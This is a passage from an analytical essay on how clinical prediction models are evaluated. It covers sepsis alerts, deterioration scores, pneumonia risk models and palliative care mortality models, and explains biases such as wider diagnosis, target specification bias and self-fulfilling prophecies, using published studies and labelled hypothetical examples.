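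The four health systems already have records that would help to settle the question. Wong, Currey and colleagues report 1,631 deaths in hospital, including 876 patients who never met the criteria for sepsis. If version 2 scored these 876 patients about as high as those who died with sepsis, it would mostly be measuring severity, whereas much lower scores would mean it was detecting something more specific to sepsis.

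## Alerts judged by whether fewer patients die

The best defence of a sepsis alert that flags people with other illnesses is that it may still save lives. If fewer patients die after a hospital installs the alert, it may not matter much whether the survivors had sepsis, internal bleeding or a clot in the lung.

This defence judges an alert by whether it reduces deaths, whereas the studies of qSOFA and the Banner alert measured how well a score predicts them. An alert can predict death very well without preventing any, for instance if staff already know which patients are dying. To show that an alert saves lives, researchers have to estimate how many of the same patients would have died without it, which is much harder than calculating an AUROC.

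### TREWS and the clinicians who confirmed its alerts

The best-known evidence comes from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a machine learning model from Johns Hopkins University. TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. The main analysis, from 2022, covers 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system flagged before they received antibiotics.

Clinicians could respond to an alert by confirming in the record that they suspected sepsis. Patients were less likely to die in hospital when a clinician did this within three hours. After the researchers adjusted for severity and how patients presented, the difference was 3.3 percentage points, a relative reduction of 18.7%. That works out to death rates of about 14% with confirmation within three hours and 18% without it.

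All 6,877 patients had an alert, so the analysis compares patients whose alerts got a quick response with patients whose alerts got a slow response or none. It doesn't compare hospitals that have TREWS with hospitals that don't. The two groups of patients may have differed before anyone responded. A clinician can quickly confirm sepsis in a patient with a fever and a cough, but may hesitate over a confused patient with a normal temperature and a failing heart, who is also more likely to die.

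Suppose 1,000 patients with sepsis set off an alert. In 500 of them the sepsis is obvious, and 10% die. In the other 500 it is hard to recognise, and 25% die. Clinicians promptly confirm 80% of the obvious cases and 40% of the hard ones, but confirming an alert has no effect on survival. Of the 600 patients with a confirmed alert, 90 die (15%), compared with 85 of the other 400 (21%). The death rate is 6 points lower in the confirmed group only because more of its cases were obvious.

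Adjustment can remove such a gap only if the record contains the factors that made some cases more difficult. The record contains blood pressure and lactate, but may not show that a doctor thought the patient was near the end of life, or that the ward was short of staff that night. Timing can also favour the confirmed group, because a patient who dies an hour after the alert counts as unconfirmed unless somebody confirmed the alert within that hour.

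Prompt confirmation may well have saved some of these patients, since it can lead to earlier antibiotics. But the study can't show how much of the 3.3 points came from that. It also leaves out patients TREWS flagged who did not have sepsis, so it would not detect any harm from treating them.

### What the FDA cleared in 2026

In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device. Its maker, Bayesian Health, grew out of the research on TREWS. The device uses 115 kinds of information from a patient's record and displays "Sepsis Risk High" when it estimates that an adult has sepsis or is likely to develop it within 24 hours. The clearance covers adults in emergency departments, wards and intensive care, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. The FDA (2026) says staff should not diagnose sepsis from the flag alone.

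The clearance means that the FDA considers the device "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, in this case the Sepsis ImmunoScore, not that it found fewer deaths. The FDA's summary contains no data on mortality and relies on a test of accuracy in 7,732 encounters at four hospitals. Software first ruled out encounters with no sign of infection and related organ dysfunction, and physicians then reviewed the rest to decide who had sepsis and when it began.

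| | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis encounters flagged within 24 hours of onset | 185 of 233 (79.4%) | 74.2–84.6% |
| Other encounters never flagged | 6,715 of 7,499 (89.5%) | 88.8–90.2% |
| Flags that were correct | 221 of 1,895 (11.7%) | 10.0–13.2% |

The study's preset criteria required the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed 80% in each of the first two rows. The device missed that target for sepsis encounters. The FDA cleared it on the "totality" of its performance, considering that only about 3% of the encounters involved sepsis. The ImmunoScore is for patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture, and sepsis is more common among them.

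This is better evidence of what the device detects than a fall in deaths would be, because physicians checked for sepsis itself. It is weaker evidence of whether the device gives useful warning. A flag counted as correct if it came up to 24 hours before or after sepsis began, so one that came ten hours late could still count. The inputs also include medications, procedures and requests for specialist advice, which can be signs that a doctor is already worried.

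CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* reports the company's claim that its system is the first cleared AI device to detect sepsis before clinicians suspect it. The FDA's summary doesn't give the figure that would support this claim, the number of flags that came before a clinician first ordered tests or treatment.

### Deaths before and after an alert

Comparing deaths before and after a hospital switches on an alert avoids the main problem with the TREWS study, because it counts patients whether or not anyone responded to the alert. Aaron Boussina and colleagues at the University of California San Diego made this comparison in two emergency departments for COMPOSER, a deep learning model that predicts sepsis. Their 2024 study included 6,217 patients with sepsis between January 2021 and April 2023. They used the period before the alert to estimate what the death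 rate would have been without it.

The in-hospital death rate among patients with sepsis was 1.9 percentage points lower than this estimate (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), a relative fall of 17%. The share of patients who received the full bundle of recommended sepsis treatments rose by 5 percentage points.

The extra bundles alone are unlikely to explain the fall in deaths. The published figures imply an expected death rate of about 11%. If 5 more patients in every 100 received the bundle and this prevented 1.9 deaths, the bundle would have saved 38% of those patients, over three times as many as would normally die. Faster treatment of other patients or chance could account for some of the difference. The timing of the two periods is another possible explanation, because the earlier one included two years of the pandemic and the alert was live only for about the last five months. The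 researchers adjusted for changes in the patients, but no adjustment can fully separate the effect of an alert from the effects of everything else that changed at the same time.

A machine learning alert for severe sepsis and septic shock at the University of Pennsylvania did not significantly change deaths. Heather Giannini and colleagues, who described the model in 2019, ran it silently at first and then with live alerts. Its sensitivity was 26%, its specificity 98% and its PPV 29%, almost the same as those of the withdrawn Melbourne alert. Once staff could see the alerts, they ordered slightly more lactate tests and fluids, and patients who went to intensive care got there sooner.

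This result is easy to believe, because an alert that finds a quarter of cases and slightly changes their treatment can't save many people. It doesn't rule out a small benefit or show that more sensitive alerts would also fail.

### How a sepsis death rate can fall with no life saved

COMPOSER's result is a death rate among patients with sepsis, so it depends on who counts as having sepsis. Suppose a hospital records 100 cases of sepsis in a year, and 20 of these patients die. It then installs an alert, and doctors look harder for sepsis. They record it in 50 milder cases that they would previously have called a simple infection. Two of these 50 patients die, as they would have without the alert. The hospital now has 22 deaths among 150 cases, so its sepsis death rate has fallen from 20% to 14.7%.

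If the hospital treats 1,100 patients with infections in all, its figures might look like this:

| Deaths | Before the alert | After the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded sepsis | 20 of 100 (20%) | 22 of 150 (14.7%) |
| Infection without recorded sepsis | 12 of 1,000 (1.2%) | 10 of 950 (1.1%) |
| All patients with an infection | 32 of 1,100 (2.9%) | 32 of 1,100 (2.9%) |

The death rate falls in both groups, although the same 32 people die. The 50 patients who changed groups were less ill than the others with recorded sepsis but more ill than the average patient with a simple infection. Epidemiologists call this the Will Rogers phenomenon, after a joke about migrants who raised the average intelligence of both the state they left and the state they moved to.

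An alert could easily cause such a shift, because it prompts doctors to order the culture and antibiotics that Sepsis-3 requires. A patient with mild pneumonia and slightly abnormal kidney results might meet the definition only because the alert fired. Adjusting for severity helps if the records describe the new cases well, but it won't remove the whole effect if those cases are milder in ways nobody recorded.

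There is good evidence that sepsis diagnosis has widened in this way, at least in the United States. In 2017 Chanu Rhee and colleagues compared two ways of counting sepsis cases at 409 American hospitals from 2009 to 2014. One used the diagnosis codes on insurance claims, and the other applied the same clinical criteria to hospital records in every year.

| Average change per year, 2009–2014 | Claims codes | Clinical criteria |
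|---|---|---|
| Cases of sepsis | +10.3% | +0.6% (not significant) |
| Deaths in hospital among those cases | −7.0% | −3.3% |

Over five years, these rates of change compound to a fall in mortality of about 30% by the codes and 15% by the clinical criteria, so about half of the apparent improvement seems to come from coding more patients as having sepsis. Even the smaller fall may not represent lives saved, because Rhee and colleagues found no significant change when they counted patients who either died in hospital or left for hospice care. Some patients who would once have died in hospital were probably dying elsewhere.

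Peter Lindenauer and colleagues found a similar pattern for pneumonia in 2012. Between 2003 and 2009, American hospitals recorded fewer patients with pneumonia as the main diagnosis and more with sepsis as the main diagnosis and pneumonia as a secondary one. Mortality fell in both groups. But when the researchers combined both groups with patients whose main diagnosis was respiratory failure, mortality had hardly changed.

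These trends were unrelated to any particular alert, so they show only that the problem can be large. For wider diagnosis to explain COMPOSER's whole result, recorded cases would have had to rise by about a quarter if the added patients had a 2% death rate, or by about a third if the rate was 4%. An increase of that size would be easy to see in the monthly counts. Recorded cases also don't rise with every alert. The rate of sepsis did not change significantly with the switch to version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model.

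### The Epic Deterioration Index at 11 hospitals

Unlike a sepsis alert, the Epic Deterioration Index estimates the risk that a patient will get worse for any reason. Its label combines deaths with transfers to intensive care. A high score for a patient who is bleeding internally is correct, so the problem of flagging very sick patients who don't have sepsis hardly applies.

RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital group, tested the index at 11 hospitals in a study of 23,132 patients published in *NEJM AI* in 2026. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) describes an index that combines 31 items from the record, including vital signs, blood results, nurses' assessments and age, and updates every 15 minutes. A score above 60 sends a message to the phones of the rapid response team, critical care staff who go to patients on ordinary wards.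 Becker's Hospital Review reports that the hospitals chose to alert this team rather than the bedside nurse or the patient's own doctor, after adjusting a version of the alert that was too sensitive.

In-hospital mortality among patients who scored above 60 fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The share of these patients the team evaluated rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, and transfers to intensive care did not rise sharply.

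Wider diagnosis of sepsis can't explain this fall, because software assigned patients to the high-risk group by score. But the mix of patients in that group could still have changed. The score relies on readings that nurses take, and more frequent readings could catch brief peaks in less ill patients, making the benefit look larger than it was. Early treatment could have the opposite effect by keeping some patients below 60, so that those who still crossed it were sicker on average.

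Pennic reports an 18% reduction in the odds of death after adjustment for risk. Without adjustment, the fall in mortality from 23.1% to 18.6% is a 24% reduction in the odds. The later patients therefore seem to have started at somewhat lower risk, which accounts for about a quarter of the improvement. The adjusted figure means about 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 high-risk patients.

The extra visits by the rapid response team probably did not prevent all 3.3 of those deaths. The team saw about 12 more patients in every 100, and at a death rate of 23.1%, fewer than three of them would have died without a visit. The extra visits could explain the whole effect only if these patients were at unusually high risk and the team saved nearly all who would otherwise have died. The team may also have reached other patients sooner, which the visit count doesn't reflect.

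RWJBarnabas Health attributes the benefit to a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and the automatic messages. At about the same time, the group was also still introducing Epic's record system, which it expected to finish in October 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

The outcome was also death in hospital, which raises the problem Rhee and colleagues found with hospice care. A rapid response team visiting a very ill patient sometimes discusses whether the patient wants more treatment. If more patients then left for a hospice, deaths in hospital would fall without anyone living longer. Counting deaths within 30 or 90 days, wherever they happen, would avoid this problem.

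The study's before-and-after comparison reasonably supports the idea that the whole programme helped. It can't prove that rapid response visits can reverse deterioration on the ward, although Pennic writes that the study "proved" this.

### Antibiotics for patients without an infection

A false alarm from a deterioration score takes up some of the rapid response team's time, while one from a sepsis alert can also lead staff to give antibiotics and fluids.

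Antibiotics and fluids can both harm a patient who doesn't need them. In 2017 Pranita Tamma and colleagues reported on 1,488 adults who received antibiotics at the Johns Hopkins Hospital. One in five had an adverse effect, such as kidney damage or an abnormal blood count. About 19% of the antibiotic courses were unnecessary, and a fifth of those caused an adverse effect. Large volumes of fluid can worsen breathing in patients with heart or kidney failure, who can easily trigger a sepsis alert.

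According to the FDA's figures, the Bayesian Health device flagged 185 encounters with sepsis and 784 without it. If staff gave unnecessary antibiotics in one in five of the encounters without sepsis, and a fifth of the patients given them had an adverse effect, about 31 people would be harmed. That harm may be justified if the alerts led to earlier treatment in many of the 185 encounters with sepsis, but not if staff had already recognised nearly all of those cases.

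Wrongly suspecting sepsis can also delay the right response. Pennic reports that the RWJBarnabas system doesn't message the rapid response team if a sepsis alert has fired for the patient in the previous six hours. The rule spares staff repeated alarms. But if a patient who is bleeding internally triggers the sepsis alert first, the hospital could treat for infection while the team best placed to find the bleeding gets no message.

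A fall in deaths is therefore more direct evidence for a deterioration score than for a sepsis alert. A hospital that sees fewer deaths after installing a sepsis alert still needs to know whether a general alert would have saved the same patients with fewer unnecessary antibiotics.

### Study designs that avoid these problems

The simplest protection against wider diagnosis is to count deaths among all patients, or among a group whose membership the alert can't change. But alerts affect only a small share of patients, so studies of this kind have to be very large. Suppose 2% of patients die in hospital, sepsis causes a third of those deaths, and an alert prevents a tenth of the sepsis deaths. Overall mortality then falls from 2% to 1.93%. With *p* as the average death rate and *Δ* as the difference between the groups, a common rule for the number of patients needed in each group is:

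*n* = 16 *p* (1 − *p*) / *Δ*²

Here that comes to about 700,000 per group, which explains why researchers prefer to study only patients with sepsis.

A study can be smaller if the score also runs in the comparison group, hidden from staff. Kaiser Permanente, an American health care provider, introduced a deterioration alert at its hospitals one after another. Researchers compared patients who crossed the alert threshold at hospitals with live alerts with those who crossed it at hospitals where nobody saw the score. After adjustment, deaths within 30 days were about 16% lower with live alerts. The same calculation selected both groups, so doctors' diagnostic habits could not affect which patients were included. The hospitals still differed in other ways because no one assigned the alert at random.

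A regression discontinuity study uses the alert threshold as a substitute for random assignment. Patients who score just above and just below it are almost equally ill, but only those above it get an alert, so a sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold probably comes from the response to the alert. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) used this method to study the Epic Deterioration Index in 9,938 patients at an academic hospital. The alert reduced the share of patients who had a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points.

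That is a large effect, but it applies only to patients near the threshold, and the outcome was not death. The outcome also included rapid response calls as bad events, whereas RWJBarnabas counted more visits by such a team as a success. If the alert led doctors and nurses to discuss a patient themselves instead of calling the team, the measured outcome would improve even if the patient's condition did not.

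Random assignment deals with the widest range of problems. Researchers usually randomise whole wards or doctors rather than individual patients, because a doctor who has learned from alerts on some patients will treat the others differently too. NEJM Journal Watch describes a trial of a warning score based on nurses' records, which covered 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions. In units with the score, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients.

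That score uses the kind of information that leaks into the Epic Sepsis Model. Nurses who are worried about a patient take more readings and write more notes, and the software picks up this pattern. The doctor who gets the alert may not know that a nurse is worried, whereas they would already know about their own suspicion. The risk of death was 36% lower after adjustment, which is still surprising because many people who die in hospital are there for palliative care, and no alert would save them.

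*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality (2024)* reports a randomised trial of a model that predicts death from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The trial involved 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients died in the group with alerts and 4.3% in the group without them. The developers trained the model on deaths and presented it to doctors as a warning of death, so its training label matched its purpose. The doctors had to work out what was wrong with each patient.

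The strongest evidence that a sepsis alert can save lives comes from a trial in Saudi Arabia. The alert used qSOFA, a score that predicts death better than it finds sepsis. In 2024 Yaseen Arabi and colleagues reported on 60,055 patients in 45 wards at five hospitals. They switched on the alert in one group of wards at a time, in random order (a stepped-wedge trial). After adjustment, deaths in hospital within 90 days were 15% lower with the alert (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). Wider diagnosis of sepsis can't explain this difference, because the trial counted deaths among all patients on those wards, whether or not sepsis was recorded.

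The trial is serious evidence against the claim that a sepsis alert must be good at recognising sepsis to be worth having, but it doesn't show why fewer patients died. Staff may have treated sepsis sooner, or the alert may have brought a doctor to very ill patients whether or not they had sepsis. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by using the same alert on all wards but randomising its wording, so that some staff read "possible sepsis", with a prompt for antibiotics, and others read "this patient is getting worse".

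## Predicted death used to decide who needs care: pneumonia and palliative care

Hospitals can also use a prediction of death to decide who gets care. An accurate prediction can still lead to the wrong decision, because a patient's risk of dying is not the same as their need for care. Pneumonia researchers took a low risk of death as a sign that a patient could safely go home, while developers of palliative care models take a high risk as a sign that a patient needs help with symptoms and decisions.

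### Choosing which pneumonia patients could go home

In the mid-1990s a Pittsburgh research group set out to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could treat at home. Most patients would be more comfortable there, and hospital care cost 18 to 28 times as much, according to estimates cited by Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*.

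In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) used the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom died there. They trained eight models on 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The models used 46 items, such as age, breathing rate, blood results and a history of asthma, to predict death in hospital. Among the 30% of patients each model rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died.

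*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) used the same records to build sets of if-then rules. The doctors on the project wanted a death rate of no more than about 1% among patients labelled low risk. One set of rules labelled 1,521 of the test patients (35%) low risk, and 15 of them (about 1%) died.

But all of these patients were in hospital, so Cooper and colleagues explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They considered it unethical to test this by sending patients home at random, and instead suggested a trial that would randomise doctors to use the finished model or work without it.

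Another problem was that the inputs were the most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours in hospital, and a doctor deciding whether to admit someone would not yet have seen all of them.

### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

One rule the software learned was that pneumonia patients with asthma are less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that the pattern was real. Doctors usually admitted patients with asthma directly to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Their risk would have been much higher than average without hospital care, but a doctor who relied on the rule might have sent them home.

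The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The group still chose logistic regression for use with patients. The logistic regression model contained the same mistake about asthma, but people could see the weight and change it, whereas they couldn't tell what other mistakes of this kind remained in a neural network.

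Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues re-analysed the 14,199 records with a model that is both accurate and easy to inspect:

log [*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *b*₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here *p* is the risk of death. Each input *x*ⱼ has its own curve *f*ⱼ, which a doctor can look at and redraw. The last sum covers ten pairs of inputs that matter in combination. The model's AUROC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.843.

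Asthma again seemed to lower the risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The 1990s group had not noticed the other two. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. They also found a jump in risk at about age 86 and suggest that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, though the jump could be an artefact of the model. If the oldest patients did receive less treatment, their recorded risk would be too high, much as extra care made the recorded risk for asthma patients too low.

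The intensive care explanation is plausible, but the 2015 paper doesn't report how many patients with asthma went to intensive care or how the rest of them fared. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. Doctors may also have admitted them with milder pneumonia as a precaution. Either practice would lower the death rate among admitted patients with asthma even if intensive care made no difference. Sending these patients home would be less dangerous if their pneumonia was mild than if they survived because of intensive care.

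### Risk with and without treatment

Let *x* stand for everything the doctor knows about a patient on arrival. Two different risks are easy to confuse:

- *R*_usual(*x*) is the chance of death with the care that such patients usually receive.
- *R*_home(*x*) is the chance of death if doctors send the same patients home.

Suppose a share *q*(*x*) of such patients usually go to intensive care and the rest go to an ordinary ward. Then:

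*R*_usual(*x*) = *q*(*x*) *R*_ICU(*x*) + [1 − *q*(*x*)] *R*_ward(*x*)

A model trained on deaths in hospital estimates *R*_usual. A doctor deciding on admission needs to know how much hospital care would reduce the risk, which is *R*_home(*x*) − *R*_usual(*x*). *R*_home does not appear in the equation, so researchers can't work it out from inpatient records, however many they have.

In the following made-up example, 10,000 patients have pneumonia and 1,000 of them also have asthma.

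| | Asthma (1,000) | No asthma (9,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Usually go to intensive care | 80% | 10% |
| Risk of death in intensive care | 5% | 6% |
| Risk of death on a ward | 15% | 12% |
| Risk with usual care | 7% | 11.4% |
| Risk at home | 25% | 15% |
| Reduction due to hospital care | 18 points | 3.6 points |

About 11% of all these patients die with usual care, as in the real data. Suppose the hospital wants to free 1,000 beds and sends home the group with the lowest predicted risk. It would choose patients with asthma, and 250 of them would die instead of 70, or 180 extra deaths. If it sent home 1,000 patients without asthma, 150 would die instead of 114, or 36 extra deaths. The hospital would make the worse choice even though the predicted risks under usual care, 7% with asthma and 11.4% without, are exactly right.

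Whether such a model is good depends on its use. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana says the pneumonia model would suit a health insurer but needs repair before it is used to guide treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under usual care, and the model predicts that well.

Caruana and colleagues list several possible repairs, none fully satisfactory. Developers can delete asthma from the inputs, but the model might recover much of the same information from data on wheezing or chronic lung disease. They can retrain the model without any asthma patients, but then it has no basis for predicting those patients' risk. They can relabel every asthma patient as having died, but that treats intensive treatment as if it were death. Or an expert can raise the risk for asthma by hand, but the records don't show how much to raise it.

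Fixing the model by raising its predicted risk for patients with asthma is likely to make it look less accurate, because the test patients received the same special care as the training patients. A developer who compared only AUROCs would therefore keep the dangerous version.

### Target specification bias

In *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, Tal (2023) calls this kind of mismatch target specification bias. It arises when the outcome that decision-makers want to predict differs from the one the labels represent. In the pneumonia case, doctors wanted to know how patients would fare if all of them received the same care, but the labels recorded how patients fared with the care they actually got.

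Recording deaths more accurately wouldn't fix this, because the deaths were already counted correctly and few patients with asthma did die. Adding more patients from the same hospitals would make the 7% in the example more precise, but wouldn't bring it closer to the 25% that matters.

Tal distinguishes this from proxy bias, in which the label and the target are different kinds of things, as when the cost of care is used to measure illness. In the pneumonia case both are deaths, but under different conditions. Tal therefore argues that picking a better label can't completely solve the problem.

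A better label may still reduce the problem. In their 2005 study, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues used data on 2,287 patients, including some outpatients. They counted an outcome as bad if the patient died within 30 days, had a severe complication, or was first admitted to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock. An asthma patient who arrived with respiratory failure and survived in intensive care would now count as a bad outcome, but one who was admitted there as a precaution and never got worse would still count as low risk. Including outpatients doesn't solve this either, since doctors had presumably sent home the patients who seemed well enough.

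Tal takes his remedy from metrology, the science of measurement. The official definition of the second refers to a caesium atom free from outside disturbance, which no laboratory can achieve. Physicists estimate how far each atomic clock departs from that ideal and report the uncertainty. Tal similarly wants developers to state which conditions must be equal for all patients, then estimate how far actual care departed from them.

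This is good advice, but it is harder to follow in a hospital than in a physics laboratory. Physicists can change the density of the atoms and observe the effect on the clock, but doctors can't withhold intensive care from patients with asthma to see what happens. Statistical methods for estimating treatment effects can help, but only if the records include doctors' reasons for treating some patients differently.

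Developers also have to say which treatment they assume every patient gets. In the example, patients with asthma would have a slightly lower risk than the others if everyone went to intensive care (5% against 6%), but a much higher risk if everyone stayed at home (25% against 15%). Tal allows for this by noting that doctors may want to compare predictions under several treatments. For a decision about admission, at least one of those treatments has to be care at home.

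### Predictions that come true because doctors act on them

If hospitals had sent patients with asthma home, someone would probably have noticed the mistake, because patients with low predicted risks would have died and the model's accuracy would have dropped. The opposite mistake, withholding treatment from patients with a high predicted risk of death, is harder to detect because more of those patients then die and the predictions look correct.

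*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows mathematically that a model can harm patients and still separate those who die from those who survive as well as it did before doctors started using it. In a made-up example, a hospital treats 1,000 patients with one type of cancer. Half have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of these patients die within a year, compared with 20% of the others. A model flags the patients with fast-growing tumours. Doctors conclude that treatment is unlikely to save them and stop giving it, although it was prolonging many of their lives.

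| | Everyone treated | Flagged patients not treated |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among 500 flagged patients | 200 | 300 |
| Deaths among 500 other patients | 100 | 100 |
| Sensitivity for death | 67% | 75% |
| Specificity for death | 57% | 67% |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.71 |

A hundred more patients die, and the AUROC goes up.

A calibration check, which compares predicted risks with observed death rates, would show that 60% of flagged patients died when the model had predicted 40%. If the hospital then retrained the model on the new data, the model would predict 60% and appear well calibrated again, and the records would no longer show that these patients could have benefited from treatment.

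Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has not changed patients' outcomes and so has been useless for decisions. Good calibration after launch is therefore not proof of success. If the model is helping, flagged patients should die less often than it predicted.

### Why palliative care models predict death

Palliative care aims to relieve pain, breathlessness and distress, and to help patients and families make decisions. Patients can receive it alongside treatment meant to prolong their lives. Specialist teams are small, and many patients who could benefit never get a referral.

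In 2017 Anand Avati and colleagues at Stanford University described a model to find such patients automatically. Hospital records contained no reliable measure of who needed palliative care, so the researchers trained the model to predict death between 3 and 12 months ahead. They reasoned that a referral in the last three months of life would often come too late to help fully. They set the upper limit at a year because later deaths were harder to predict and the palliative care team had limited time.

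The data covered 221,284 patients. For each one, the researchers chose a date when the patient had contact with the hospital and gave the model the previous year's diagnoses, procedures, prescriptions and visits. The 15,713 patients labeled positive died 3 to 12 months after that date, and the 205,571 labeled negative were alive after 12 months.

The AUROC was 0.93 for all patients and 0.87 for those admitted to hospital. At a threshold where 90% of flagged patients were positive cases, the model found about a third of all positive cases.

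The time window works better for planning a service than for measuring need. A patient with severe pain and three weeks to live plainly needs palliative care, but that moment is not labeled as a positive example.

Avati and colleagues checked the label against clinical judgement. Palliative care staff reviewed the records of 50 patients with high scores and considered all 50 suitable for referral, including some who had lived for more than a year. This is good evidence that most patients with high scores were suitable, and it suggests that the share was at least 94%. But the review didn't include patients with low scores, so it can't show how many of them were also suitable.

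The same question arises for Epic's End-of-Life Care Index, whose pooled AUROC for death was 0.76. In the largest study that Patel and colleagues list, of 215,731 people aged 65 or over, a cutoff of 45 flagged 23% of those who died, and 22% of flagged patients died. Even if death were a perfect measure of need, this cutoff would miss about three in four of the patients who needed palliative care.

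The index also had a higher AUROC in that study (0.82) than in two studies of cancer patients (0.71 and 0.73), probably because many people over 65 are easy to rule out. A palliative care team usually has to choose among sicker patients, like those in the cancer studies.

### Trials of mortality predictions

The best-known trial, at the University of Pennsylvania, tested whether predictions would lead to more serious-illness conversations, in which clinicians ask patients about their goals and wishes. In 2020 Christopher Manz and colleagues reported on 78 cancer clinicians and 14,607 patients. Groups of clinicians started using the system at different times, in random order. Each week they received an email comparing how many of these conversations they and their colleagues had held, and listing up to six patients whose predicted risk of death within 180 days was at least 10%. They also got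 a text message on the day of a patient's appointment unless they opted out.

| Visits with a serious-illness conversation | Before | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1.3% | 4.6% |
| Patients at high predicted risk | 3.6% | 15.2% |

Conversations became about four times as common at high-risk visits, though about 85% of those visits still had none. The trial tested the emails, comparisons, lists and text messages together, so it doesn't show how much the predictions contributed. Reminders about a list the clinicians drew up themselves might have worked just as well.

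In a longer follow-up in 2023, 7.5% of high-risk patients who died received cancer drugs near the end of life with the system, compared with 10.4% without it. Hospice enrolment, deaths in hospital and intensive care near the end of life did not change significantly. Less chemotherapy near the end of life may well mean better care, if patients chose to forgo it after an honest conversation. Researchers can't distinguish that from a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy by counting deaths alone, so they would have to ask patients whether they got the care they wanted.

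In a trial at the Mayo Clinic, Patrick Wilson and colleagues (2023) tested a model that predicted which inpatients would receive a palliative care consultation, instead of which would die. A palliative care team reviewed the patients with the highest scores and contacted their doctors when a consultation seemed appropriate. The rate of consultations rose by about 44%. This label is closer to the decision, but like the billing codes behind the first Epic Sepsis Model, it depends on what doctors did in the past. If they rarely referred patients with heart failure, a model trained on their referrals would give such patients low scores.

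Both trials show that predictions can prompt staff to act. But their main outcomes were conversations and consultations, which increase whenever staff respond, even if the patients they choose don't have the greatest needs.

### Do patients' needs follow their risk of death?

The most useful study would survey a large group of patients about their symptoms and unmet needs, calculate their predicted mortality on the same day, and count how many had serious needs but a low predicted risk, and how many had few needs but a high risk. Published studies like this are hard to find, so there is no good estimate of either number, but two related studies suggest that both could be large.

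In 2011 Hsien Seow and colleagues analysed symptom scores from 10,752 cancer patients in Ontario during their last six months of life. Tiredness, drowsiness, poor appetite and breathlessness got worse as death approached, while average scores for pain, nausea, anxiety and depression stayed fairly stable. Even a perfect prediction of the date of death would have been little help in identifying which of these patients were in pain. The study included only people who died, so it can't show whether patients who lived longer had fewer symptoms.

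Hospitals often use fixed triggers, such as metastatic cancer, to prompt a palliative care consultation in intensive care. Christopher Cox and colleagues (2022) asked the families of about 250 intensive care patients about unmet needs. Patients who met a trigger had about the same level of need as those who didn't. Family members can misjudge what a patient needs, and these triggers are cruder than a mortality model, but both rest on the idea that a poor outlook indicates need.

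The formula used earlier for the Melbourne alert can roughly estimate how many patients with severe symptoms a mortality model would miss. In the Pennsylvania trial, about 16% of visits involved patients at high predicted risk. If such patients were twice as likely as others to have severe symptoms, the high-risk group would contain 27% of all patients with severe symptoms. If they were three times as likely, it would contain 36%, and nearly two-thirds of the patients with severe symptoms would still not be on the clinicians' list.

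Specialists define the need for palliative care more by patients' symptoms and distress than by how long they are expected to live. In 2016 David Hui and colleagues asked an international panel of 60 experts when cancer patients should see a palliative care team, and the panel agreed on 11 main criteria. Most concern needs or complications, such as severe physical symptoms, emotional distress, delirium or a patient's own request. Two depend on how far the disease has advanced, and only one of those includes expected survival.

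### The case for ranking patients by risk of death

The practical defence of these models is that a team with time for ten new patients a week has to choose them somehow. Every hospital can obtain dates of death, and a label based on them doesn't repeat past referral habits. Needs are harder to use because they change from week to week and often go unrecorded. A list ordered by risk of death is probably better than waiting for busy doctors to remember to refer patients. The Stanford review supports this, since the patients at the top of the list were suitable.

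The defence is strongest for serious-illness conversations. These are meant to find out what patients want while they can still decide, and their urgency depends directly on how long the patient has left. A patient who may die within six months has reason to discuss these wishes now, even if they are not in pain.

The case for using predicted death is weaker for relief of symptoms, because hospitals can ask patients how they feel. In 2022 Ethan Basch and colleagues reported on a trial of 1,191 people with metastatic cancer at 52 American practices. Half the practices asked patients to report their symptoms every week, by computer or telephone, and alerted a nurse to severe or worsening ones. Patients completed more than 90% of the questionnaires, and after three months they had better physical function and symptom control than patients at the other practices. People who agree to join a trial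 may be more willing than others to answer weekly questions, and some patients are too ill or confused to do so. For those patients, staff would need to ask a family member or assess the symptoms themselves.

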